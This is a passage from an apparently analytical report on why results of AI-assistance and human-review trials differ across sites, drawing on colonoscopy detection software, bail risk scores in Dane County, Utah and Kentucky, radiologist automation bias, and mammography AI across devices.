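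result at site i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average effect across sites, uᵢ is the real departure of site i from that average, and eᵢ is chance error. The variance of uᵢ, written τ² (tau squared), is the between-site variation. Analysts estimate it from how much more the results vary than chance error alone would produce. Each trial's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), which limits the influence of very large trials. A very large trial estimates the effect precisely at its own hospitals, but those hospitals cover only some of the possible settings. In the GI Genius trials, CADILLAC has 41% of the weight if the true effect is assumed to be the same everywhere, and the pooled ratio is 1.11. With random effects, which allow the true effect to vary between sites, CADILLAC has 15% of the weight and the ratio is 1.15.

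Suppose twelve benefit offices each run a human-review trial. On average, review prevents 3.0 errors per 1,000 claims, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard deviation between sites, τ, is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or about 2 to 4, so review clearly prevents errors on average.

A thirteenth office wants to know what review would do in its own building. For that it needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect at a new, similar site is expected to fall:

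prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from Student's distribution, usually with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are sites. For twelve sites t is 2.23, larger than the usual 1.96 because twelve results give only a rough estimate of τ. The interval is 3.0 ± 2.23 × √(2.25 + 0.25), which runs from about −0.5 to 6.5. At the lower end, reviewers would introduce slightly more errors than they remove. Under the model, the probability of an effect below zero is about 4%. An office that needs to prevent at least 1 error per 1,000 to justify the cost has about a 12% chance of falling short, even though the average effect is three times what it needs.

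More data narrows the two intervals very differently. The example implies that each office's own result has a standard error of about 0.87.

| Evidence | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new office |
|---|---|---|
| 12 offices | 2.0 to 4.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| 12 offices, four times as many claims in each | 2.1 to 3.9 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| 48 offices | 2.5 to 3.5 | −0.1 to 6.1 |

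Even with data from an unlimited number of offices, the prediction interval would run from about 0 to 6, because the offices really do differ. It can become much narrower only if researchers find out why they differ and the new office knows which kind it is. Adjusting for the mix of claims, as described earlier, is one way to use that knowledge.

Meta-analyses more often report I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. In the example it is 75%. It would rise to 92% if every trial had four times as many claims, even though the differences between offices would be the same. A high I² can therefore come from large trials as well as from sites that vary a lot, and a new site can't work out from I² alone what range of effects to expect.

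For the eleven GI Genius trials, a standard random-effects calculation on the log ratios gives an I² of about 65%. The average ratio is 1.15, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.23, almost exactly the published one, and a prediction interval of 0.94 to 1.41. If doctors in a new setting find adenomas in 35% of colonoscopies without the software, they could find them in anywhere from 33% to 49% with it. The rate at a single hospital might fall outside that range, because most of these trials averaged their results over several centres.

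Other pooled results look similar. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, combined five trials and found an average ratio of 1.17 (1.07 to 1.29) with a prediction interval of 0.95 to 1.46. They cite the width of that interval as a reason to test the software further before making it routine in training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled nine trials and found an odds ratio of 1.24 (0.98 to 1.58) with a τ² of 0.10. With those figures, the formula gives a prediction interval of about 0.6 to 2.8, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

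### Why the results differ

One proposed explanation is that the software helps most when doctors miss a lot without it. According to Medical Dialogues' *AI-assisted colonoscopy increases polyp and adenoma detection in routine screening, finds research*, Soleymanjahi and colleagues found a larger benefit for doctors with lower detection rates. At first sight, the trials in the 2026 list fit this explanation. The median ratio was about 1.39 in the 15 trials where doctors without software found adenomas in fewer than 30% of patients, and about 1.03 in the six where they found them in at least 60%.

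However, this comparison exaggerates the pattern. A trial in which doctors happen to find few adenomas in the control group will have both a low control rate and a high ratio. A hospital that already finds adenomas in 62% of patients can't reach a ratio above 1.61, because its rate can't exceed 100%. The control rate also depends on the patients, since older people have more adenomas, and ten of the 15 trials with low rates took place in China, mostly with Chinese products. Trials of less experienced doctors don't support the explanation either. Altal and colleagues pooled five of them and found an average ratio of 1.17, no higher than the overall 1.21. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, examined subgroups by doctors' experience and by the reason for the colonoscopy, and found the data too weak for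 firm conclusions about either.

A second explanation is that the doctors knew they were in an experiment. Marks on a screen can't be hidden from the doctor, so all the trials of detection software that Downes and colleagues reviewed were unblinded. A doctor who believes in the software may search harder when it is on, or less hard when it is off, and the strength of such beliefs will vary between hospitals. Being watched may also improve performance in both groups, as it may have done in Aberdeen. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that doctors using the software spent about half a minute longer withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. But longer withdrawal can't explain all of the improvement. Shinozaki and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 17 trials in which withdrawal times differed or were poorly reported, and eight of the 13 remaining products still raised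 detection.

The outcome measure also leaves room for variation, because the adenoma detection rate counts a colonoscopy as a success whether the doctor finds one tiny adenoma or a large one. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found 0.98 adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.78 without. For advanced growths, which are closer to cancer, the figures were 0.16 and 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of patients with at least one advanced growth rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors using the software also removed almost two extra harmless polyps in every ten colonoscopies.

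If most of the extra adenomas are small, the gain at a given hospital depends on how many small ones its doctors were already finding. Two hospitals that find the same number of dangerous growths could report very different benefits. The usual argument for the detection rate is that a rise of one percentage point goes with about 3% fewer cancers between examinations. That figure comes from comparing doctors with higher and lower rates, so it may not apply to a rise that comes mainly from small adenomas.

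The hospitals that run trials may be unusual. Of the 48 trials in the 2026 meta-analysis, 26 took place at a single centre. When Shinozaki and colleagues left those out, only GI Genius still had a statistically significant benefit, although the estimates for other products generally pointed the same way. When they left out the 29 trials with links to manufacturers, only CADEYE and GI Genius still had a significant benefit. For most products, the case for a benefit therefore depends heavily on single-centre or industry-linked trials. This doesn't prove that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because significance is harder to reach with less data.

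### Site selection bias

The prediction interval applies to a new site only if that site resembles the sites in the trials. Site selection bias arises when a site's chance of adopting or testing a programme is related to how well the programme works there.

The clearest measurement comes from energy conservation, not colonoscopy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied Opower, an American programme that sends electricity customers information to encourage them to save energy. Opower ran separate randomised trials at 111 sites, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, and the predictions substantially overstated the savings.

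Two mechanisms contributed to the bias. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Utilities also started with the customers who used the most electricity, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to others. The bias remained even though the first ten trials were properly randomised, and ten trials is more replication than most programmes get. A World Bank blog post on the study gives close social networks as an example of the unmeasured local differences that adjustment can miss.

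Colonoscopy research shows a similar decline. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* lists early meta-analyses of five to 14 trials, with pooled ratios for adenoma detection between 1.44 and 1.77. The later figure, from 44 trials, is 1.21. Part of this drop is due to a difference in measures, because some of the early figures are odds ratios, which are larger than ratios of rates when an outcome is common. Expressed as an odds ratio, the later result is about 1.39, still below all the early ones. The remaining drop may be because the first hospitals to test the software were more enthusiastic about it, or because more of the early trials overestimated its benefit by chance.

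In the invented example, suppose the twelve offices took part because their managers already had strong review teams, and that the average effect in other offices is 1.5 errors per 1,000. With the same spread, the correct prediction interval for the other offices would be about −2 to 5 instead of −0.5 to 6.5, but no one could tell this from the twelve trials' data.

The direction of the bias is harder to guess for human review than for energy saving. An office that is proud of its reviewers may volunteer for a trial to prove their worth, and the result would then overstate what review does elsewhere. Another office may volunteer because its managers suspect that review wastes money and want evidence for cutting it. It therefore helps to know why the site took part and which sites declined.

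### The same trials and four different recommendations

In 2025 and 2026, four expert bodies considered whether hospitals should use the software and reached four different positions on largely the same evidence. A panel convened by the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) reviewed 44 randomised trials and found detection rates of 44.8% with the software and 37.4% without it, according to Patient Care's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025). AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against the software. The panel accepted the higher detection rate as an important indirect measure, but rated the certainty of the evidence on cancer cases and deaths as very low.

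*The BMJ* worked with the AGA on the same systematic review. Its own panel recommended against the software in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), published on 27 March (The Hospitalist, 2025). The panel's modelling suggested little or no effect on cancer cases or deaths over ten years, and possibly more colonoscopies per patient.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) drew on the *BMJ* project's evidence in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. It weakly favours CADe because the technology may reduce cancer cases and deaths to a limited extent. ESGE acknowledges that the absolute benefit is small and that patients would face more overdiagnosis and more follow-up colonoscopies.

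In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) conditionally approved six products in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). Hospitals can use them for four years while the manufacturers collect evidence on the size of the adenomas found and on later cancers. Four other products need more research before the health service will pay for them. NICE also states that the software can't replace the endoscopist's own review.

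The panels agree that the software raises the adenoma detection rate, but nobody has shown that a higher rate prevents cancer. They disagree about how much the higher rate is worth, how to weigh it against extra procedures, and whether to allow use of the software before anyone knows whether it prevents cancer.

### Polish doctors after they became used to the software

The trials compare doctors using the software with the same or similar doctors working without it. Wang and Baiocchi warned that this comparison is biased if using the software changes how doctors work without it, and a study at four Polish centres suggests that this may happen.

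Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without it. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to let doctors get used to the software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors left the result almost unchanged.

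| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after, software off | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The rate fell at every centre, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 12 points. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the biggest falls. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors there may have had more to lose, but also that unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway.

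The study was observational, and the software was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the four centres performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Faster work or different patients could have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that the software alone caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if the doctors did become less careful, the growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones. Evidence from elsewhere may point the other way, as the commentary *Long-term learning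 and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software.

If the Polish decline is real, it changes what the colonoscopy trials measure. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on and 22.4% with it off. A trial that ran only in that period would report a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate with the software on was still 3.1 points below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may come from a control group that has got worse. This is possible, but a single study in four centres can't show how much of the average gain a worse control group would explain, especially as the study's results vary so much by centre.

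A hospital that already uses the software and wants to know what would happen if it broke down should compare with the 22.4%, while one that has never used it should compare with the 28.4%. Similarly, a human-review trial in an office that automated long ago could understate what review would prevent in an office that is just starting to automate.

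## Different reviewers: bail decisions in Wisconsin and Kentucky, and radiologists reading with AI

Hospitals differ partly because their doctors differ, and most trials include too few doctors to separate the effect of the doctors from that of the hospital. A trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, is an extreme case, because one official made nearly all the decisions in the study.

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a commissioner sets the terms on which the person can go free until trial. A signature bond costs nothing up front, while cash bail requires a deposit. Dozens of US jurisdictions give the official a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), calculated from the person's age, current charge and criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. Each county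 designs its own method for turning the scores into a recommendation.

### One commissioner in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score for each case and gave the commissioner a printout if the case number was even. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, which usually took three to seven minutes each. He decided cases in both groups, so the trial measured the value of giving him advice rather than the value of human review.

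In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest. They found that the printout had little overall effect on the commissioner's decisions or on what the arrested people did next. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The commissioner's decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when he had the printout and 58% when he did not. In the printout group, 28% were arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ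 significantly between the groups.

Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the printout moved 13 in every 100 people from one kind of bond to another, and 5% of those 13 behaved differently as a result, the effect would be fewer than one person in 100. A trial with 5,000 cases would have a standard error about twice as large as that effect. The trial therefore gives better evidence about the commissioner's decisions than about their consequences.

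The decisions reflect the habits of one man, Hanson, who told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missed court dates. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he found it too coarse. He gave the recommendation less weight than the scores because he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence. A colleague who looked first at the recommendation might have changed far more decisions. Hanson also believed that the printout improved his work, and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect.

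He added that, with practice, he became better at guessing the score in cases without a printout. Wang and Baiocchi warned about this carry-over between cases. If Hanson's guesses were good, the group without printouts was partly receiving the advice too, so the trial understates the effect of introducing the score to someone who has never seen it.

### Estimating how the score would do alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, and the recommendation followed automatically, although nobody in Dane County let the score decide a case. The difference between the first and the third is the closest this trial comes to measuring the value of human review.

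They judge each decision against what the person would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail is needless if the person would have come to court and avoided another arrest, and a signature bond is a wrong release if the person then misses court or is arrested again. Some outcomes are missing, as with the rejected applicants in the car-loan trial, because when the commissioner imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it.

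Randomisation solves part of this problem. The share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or needless cash bail. Hence

change in needless cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Suppose 60% of all cases without the printout and 58% of all cases with it ended in a correct signature bond. Needless cash bail must then have risen by 2 percentage points, even though nobody can say which people were needlessly given it. With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout didn't significantly change the commissioner's error rate.

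The score alone is harder to assess, because no group had its cases decided using only the score. The 943 cases without a printout show how much can still be learned about it.

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Replacing the commissioner with the score would change nothing in the 659 cases where they agreed. In 195 cases he released somebody for whom the score recommended cash bail, and court records show what those people did. Only the other 89 disagreements are a mystery. Let q be the share of the 195 who got into trouble, and r the unknown share of the 89 who would have done so on a signature bond. Following the score would then add

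195 × (1 − 2q) + 89 × (2r − 1)

errors. The second term must lie between −89 and 89, whatever r is. So the score makes more errors than the commissioner if q is below about 27%, even in the case most favourable to the score. This is very likely for new violent offences, which occurred in only about 6% of all cases. For needless cash bail alone, the same reasoning shows that the score does worse if q is below about 54%, which covers missed court dates and new arrests too.

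This simplified version ignores sampling error and uses only half the data. Ben-Michael and colleagues also use the cases with printouts, where the commissioner imposed cash bail against the recommendation in only 70 of 948 cases, so fewer outcomes are unknown. They found that relying on the score alone would have led to needless cash bail significantly more often than the commissioner's decisions did. An open-source language model, Llama 3, also did worse than the commissioner when they gave it the same information and asked it to decide.

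Whether the commissioner's advantage matters depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a wrong release. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated this threshold for each outcome. For new violent offences, the commissioner was clearly better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times as bad. Below those values the data were inconclusive, and they didn't favour the score at any value.

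The method assumes that the printout affects people only through the choice of bond. Greiner and colleagues describe two practices that cast doubt on this. The commissioner usually mentioned the score aloud when announcing his decision, and the county's pretrial office normally took the supervision level from the recommendation in cases with a printout but used its own judgement in the others. The resulting bias is probably small, because the two groups had very similar outcomes overall.

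### The same score in four Utah counties

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a similar trial in four Utah counties (Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber). The judges there worked from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers present, and researchers randomised by defendant instead of by case. The table compares the judges' decisions with those in Dane County, using percentages calculated from the two trials' published counts.

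| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the score recommended cash bail or another restriction | 36% | 35% |
| Cash bail imposed without the score | 25% | 82% |
| Cash bail imposed with the score | 26% | 76% |
| Decisions matching the recommendation, without the score | 70% | 42% |
| Decisions matching the recommendation, with the score | 76% | 48% |

The score recommended restrictions about equally often in Dane County and Utah, but the human decisions were very different. Automating bail would have raised the use of cash bail by about ten points in Dane County and cut it by almost half the caseload in Utah. An administrator in Utah who relied on the Dane County trial would wrongly expect automation to increase cash bail.

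Showing the score had a more consistent effect. In each trial, about six more decisions in every 100 matched the recommendation. In Dane County, stricter decisions for some people roughly cancelled out more lenient ones for others, so the use of cash bail barely changed. In Utah, where judges had been much harsher than the recommendations, the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

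The judges may not account for all of these differences. Utah's judges never heard from a defence lawyer, the recommendations follow local rules, and the Utah trial left out people whose out-of-state records its software could not read. The arrested people may also have differed.

Utah also shows how much the Dane County method depends on the decision-maker. The method has trouble with cases where a judge imposes cash bail against the recommendation, because the person's outcome on release is unknown. These made up 9% of cases without the printout in Dane County but 53% in Utah, where the bounds would be far too wide to be useful. Imai and colleagues therefore have to make the stronger assumption that, once they account for everything in the file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave if released. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers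 obtained the same documents the judges had seen.

### Kentucky: one tool and many judges

Kentucky used one risk tool across the whole state, so we can compare how different judges there responded to the same advice. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the state has scored defendants since 1976. In the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

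A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider the risk assessment. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers a longer period and finds that the change faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The share of people released before trial, by any route, rose only slightly. A six-month trial would have measured the early change precisely but given a misleading picture of the law's lasting effect.

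A brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018) reached a similar conclusion. The tools in both states recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The brief also describes "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the recommendations. A statewide average effect near zero can therefore include judges who changed their decisions a lot and others who ignored the tool.

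In a 2019 paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright found that judges in counties with larger white populations responded more strongly to the new policy. Fewer people there had to pay for their release, and the racial gap across the state grew. Every county used the same tool, so adjusting for defendants' scores would not remove a difference that came from the judges.

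Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), compares cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She attributes this to recommendations protecting judges from blame if a released person commits a crime. If so, the effect should be larger where judges have more to fear from a mistake, and a county's response would depend on local politics as well as its judges' skill.

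Evidence from elections supports the idea that pressure affects whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. The judges and the tool were the same over these few months, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

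The Dane County result looks unusual beside that of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), who estimate in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If Dane County's commissioner came from a similar pool, he would have had a one in ten chance of being among those who did better. However, Angelova and colleagues measure performance by misconduct among released defendants, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues also count needless bail as an error. The algorithms may differ too, since the PSA was poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones in Dane County. Because the trial had only one commissioner, it can't show whether the person, the score or the measure explains the difference.

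Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A court can reasonably expect a similar average effect from showing its judges a score. This finding is a poor guide to what would happen if the court stopped using judges for some cases, because that depends on how much its judges' decisions differ from the tool's recommendations.

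### Radiologists and the limits of experience

Researchers can recruit more radiologists for an experiment than a county court has reviewers, and can show them the same images. This makes it easier to separate differences between reviewers from differences between cases. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The effect of the AI varied widely between radiologists. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

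Radiologists who did badly without AI did not consistently gain more from it either, contrary to a common assumption. As in the colonoscopy trials, chance can create that impression, because an unlucky session without AI is usually followed by a better one, and the improvement looks like a benefit from the software. In the experiment, the quality of the AI's output best predicted whether it helped, since wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

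Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that experience does matter when the software is wrong. For the experiment, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

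| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

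The two findings are compatible if the value of experience depends on how often the software is wrong. Assume the rates in the table stay the same whatever the software's accuracy. If the software's suggestions were wrong in 5% of cases, the very experienced group would be right 80.5% of the time and the inexperienced group 76.7%. If they were wrong in 30% of cases, as in the later part of the experiment, the figures would be 71.3% and 61.7%. A trial using accurate software could find that experience barely matters, and that finding would not hold at a site with worse software. The rates in the table would probably change too, since people may learn to distrust a system that is often wrong.

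Both experiments used AI systems or simulated advice from 2023 or earlier, and readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their readings. The effect of experience was also not simple in later studies of real examinations. In the AI-STREAM study, generalists gained more from AI than specialists did, though with more false alarms. Long experience didn't clearly protect the Polish colonoscopy doctors from a fall in their detection rate.

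The most useful reviewer feature for an administrator to compare seems to be current practice, meaning how often the staff already disagree with the algorithm and in which direction. The same score had very different results in Dane County and Utah, and current practice predicted the difference. Incentives also mattered in Kentucky and around elections. Years of experience predict who will resist a bad suggestion better than they predict who will benefit overall. None of these features predicts an individual's performance well enough to replace measuring it.

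### How many reviewers a trial needs

In the Dane County trial, the printout increased agreement with the recommendation by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The standard error covers how much the estimate would vary with different cases before the same commissioner, but not how much it would vary with a different commissioner, and adding more of his cases would not fix this. Once he leaves the job, even applying the result in Dane County means applying it to a new reviewer.

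The distinction is easy to see with the invented benefits agency. Suppose that reviewers across many offices catch 50% of the algorithm's missed frauds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between reviewers. A trial gives 400 missed frauds to its reviewers, split equally among them. The standard error for the average reviewer in the wider pool is

SE = √(σ²/J + v/n)

where σ is the standard deviation between reviewers, J is the number of reviewers in the trial, n is the total number of missed frauds and v is the variance of a single result (here 0.2275). Adding cases shrinks only the second term, while adding reviewers shrinks the first.

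The effective sample size is the number of independent results, each from a different reviewer, that would give the same precision. For m cases per reviewer it is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ = σ² / (σ² + v), or 0.09 in this example, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between reviewers.

| Reviewers in the trial | Missed frauds per reviewer | 95% interval for the wider pool's average | Effective sample size |
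|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ± 30 points | 11 |
| 4 | 100 | ± 15 points | 40 |
| 16 | 25 | ± 9 points | 127 |
| 50 | 8 | ± 6 points | 245 |
| 100 | 4 | ± 6 points | 315 |

If the analyst treated the 400 results as independent, every row would have an interval of about ± 5 points. That interval is reasonable for the reviewers who took part. But if all 400 results come from one reviewer, they provide only as much information about other reviewers as 11 independent results would.

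The table also assumes that the analyst knows the spread between reviewers. The analyst can't estimate it from a trial with one reviewer. With four reviewers, estimating it from the trial would widen the interval from ± 15 to about ± 25 points. Sixteen reviewers, the number who read mammograms in MASAI, give a workable estimate, though a trial that size can still miss an unusual minority of reviewers.

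Even with unlimited cases, a trial needs at least (1.96 × σ / w)² reviewers, where σ is the spread among reviewers and w is the half-width of the interval the programme will accept. With a spread of 15 points, an interval of ± 10 requires at least 9 reviewers and an interval of ± 5 at least 35. If the spread is only 5 points, four reviewers are enough for ± 5. It is therefore worth running a small pilot to estimate the spread before deciding the size of the trial. The pilot should measure the effect of review, because reviewers who differ a lot in accuracy may differ little in how much their review improves decisions.

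The reviewers must also come from more than one place. Fifty people in the same office share a manager, a training course and a set of rules, so they represent that office well but the wider pool of reviewers poorly. The variation between sites described in the colonoscopy section adds to the variation between people. A trial can estimate both if it recruits from several offices and assigns cases to reviewers at random.

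Even if a trial estimated the pool's average perfectly, a target office with ten reviewers from that pool could easily have an average 9 points higher or lower. No trial elsewhere can remove that uncertainty, which is another reason for the office to test its own reviewers on cases with known answers.

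## New algorithm versions and different equipment

A new scanner or a software update can change which cases the algorithm flags, so the same reviewers may prevent more or fewer errors than before. In breast screening in the Swiss canton of St Gallen, one AI product, set to the same threshold throughout, flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from one make of machine and 5.0% of those from another.

### One product on three mammography machines

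Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 stored mammograms of women aged 50 to 69. Six screening sites had taken them in 2022 and 2023, on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the programme had recalled every woman whose score reached a threshold, without asking a radiologist. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, both for all the machines together and for each machine separately.

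| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Flagged at the common threshold (23) | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| The machine's own best threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
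| Cancers the radiologists found but the software cleared, common threshold | 2 (0.17 per 1,000) | 12 (2.1 per 1,000) | 2 (0.39 per 1,000) |
| The same, own threshold | 4 (0.34 per 1,000) | 8 (1.4 per 1,000) | 2 (0.39 per 1,000) |

There was little sign of this in the pooled result. Across all three machines, the software with the common threshold would have found 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for the programme's two radiologists and consensus conference, and the difference could be due to chance. On the Philips machine alone, the rate would have fallen from 5.7 to 4.0.

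The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, matter most for human review. At the common threshold, radiologists reading the cleared mammograms would have caught 0.17 otherwise missed cancers per 1,000 women on the Siemens machines and 2.1 on the Philips machines, about twelve times as many. A trial that left cleared mammograms unread and used only Siemens machines could suggest that human reading adds almost nothing, even to a clinic where it was catching a third of the cancers. Separate thresholds narrow the gap to a factor of four.

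The Philips problem goes beyond the scale of the scores. Cancers found on Siemens and GE machines had median scores of 75 and 74. Those found on Philips machines had a median of 28, and many harmless examinations on the other machines scored nearly that high. According to an iCAD executive, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that too little training on Philips images explains the difference, but also mention image processing and the positioning of the breast. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines, even though it was licensed for all three.

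The analysis included only 115 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers. Just 35 of the 130 came from Philips machines, so the 95% interval for the 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to set the thresholds on one half of the data and test them on the other, so the machine-specific results look somewhat better than they would on new patients. Each site also used one kind of machine at a time (one site switched), so differences between sites may explain part of the pattern. The differences in score remained after adjustment for age, breast density and family history.

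The thresholds would be impractical because they flag many healthy women. They were chosen using the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. Even with separate thresholds, the software flagged 12.7% of examinations, twice the 6.3% that the radiologists sent to a consensus conference.

### Upgrades to the mammography machine

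An algorithm's recall rate can also shift when the software on an existing machine is upgraded. Before GEMINI, the Aberdeen screening service tested an earlier version of Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019, all from one Hologic model. At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% in practice. After Kheiron calculated a threshold for the site, it emerged that Mia's recall rate had jumped on a different date on each of four machines, each time coinciding with an upgrade of that machine's own software.

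Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled after the machines' software was upgraded, from 8–13% to 24–39%, although Mia itself had not changed. The first readers, who were radiologists and other staff, recalled about as many women as before. The upgrades happened at different times, so a change in the women or the season is unlikely to explain the rise. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, Mia recalled 13.0% of the women and found 91.4% of the cancers detected at screening, while the first readers recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%.

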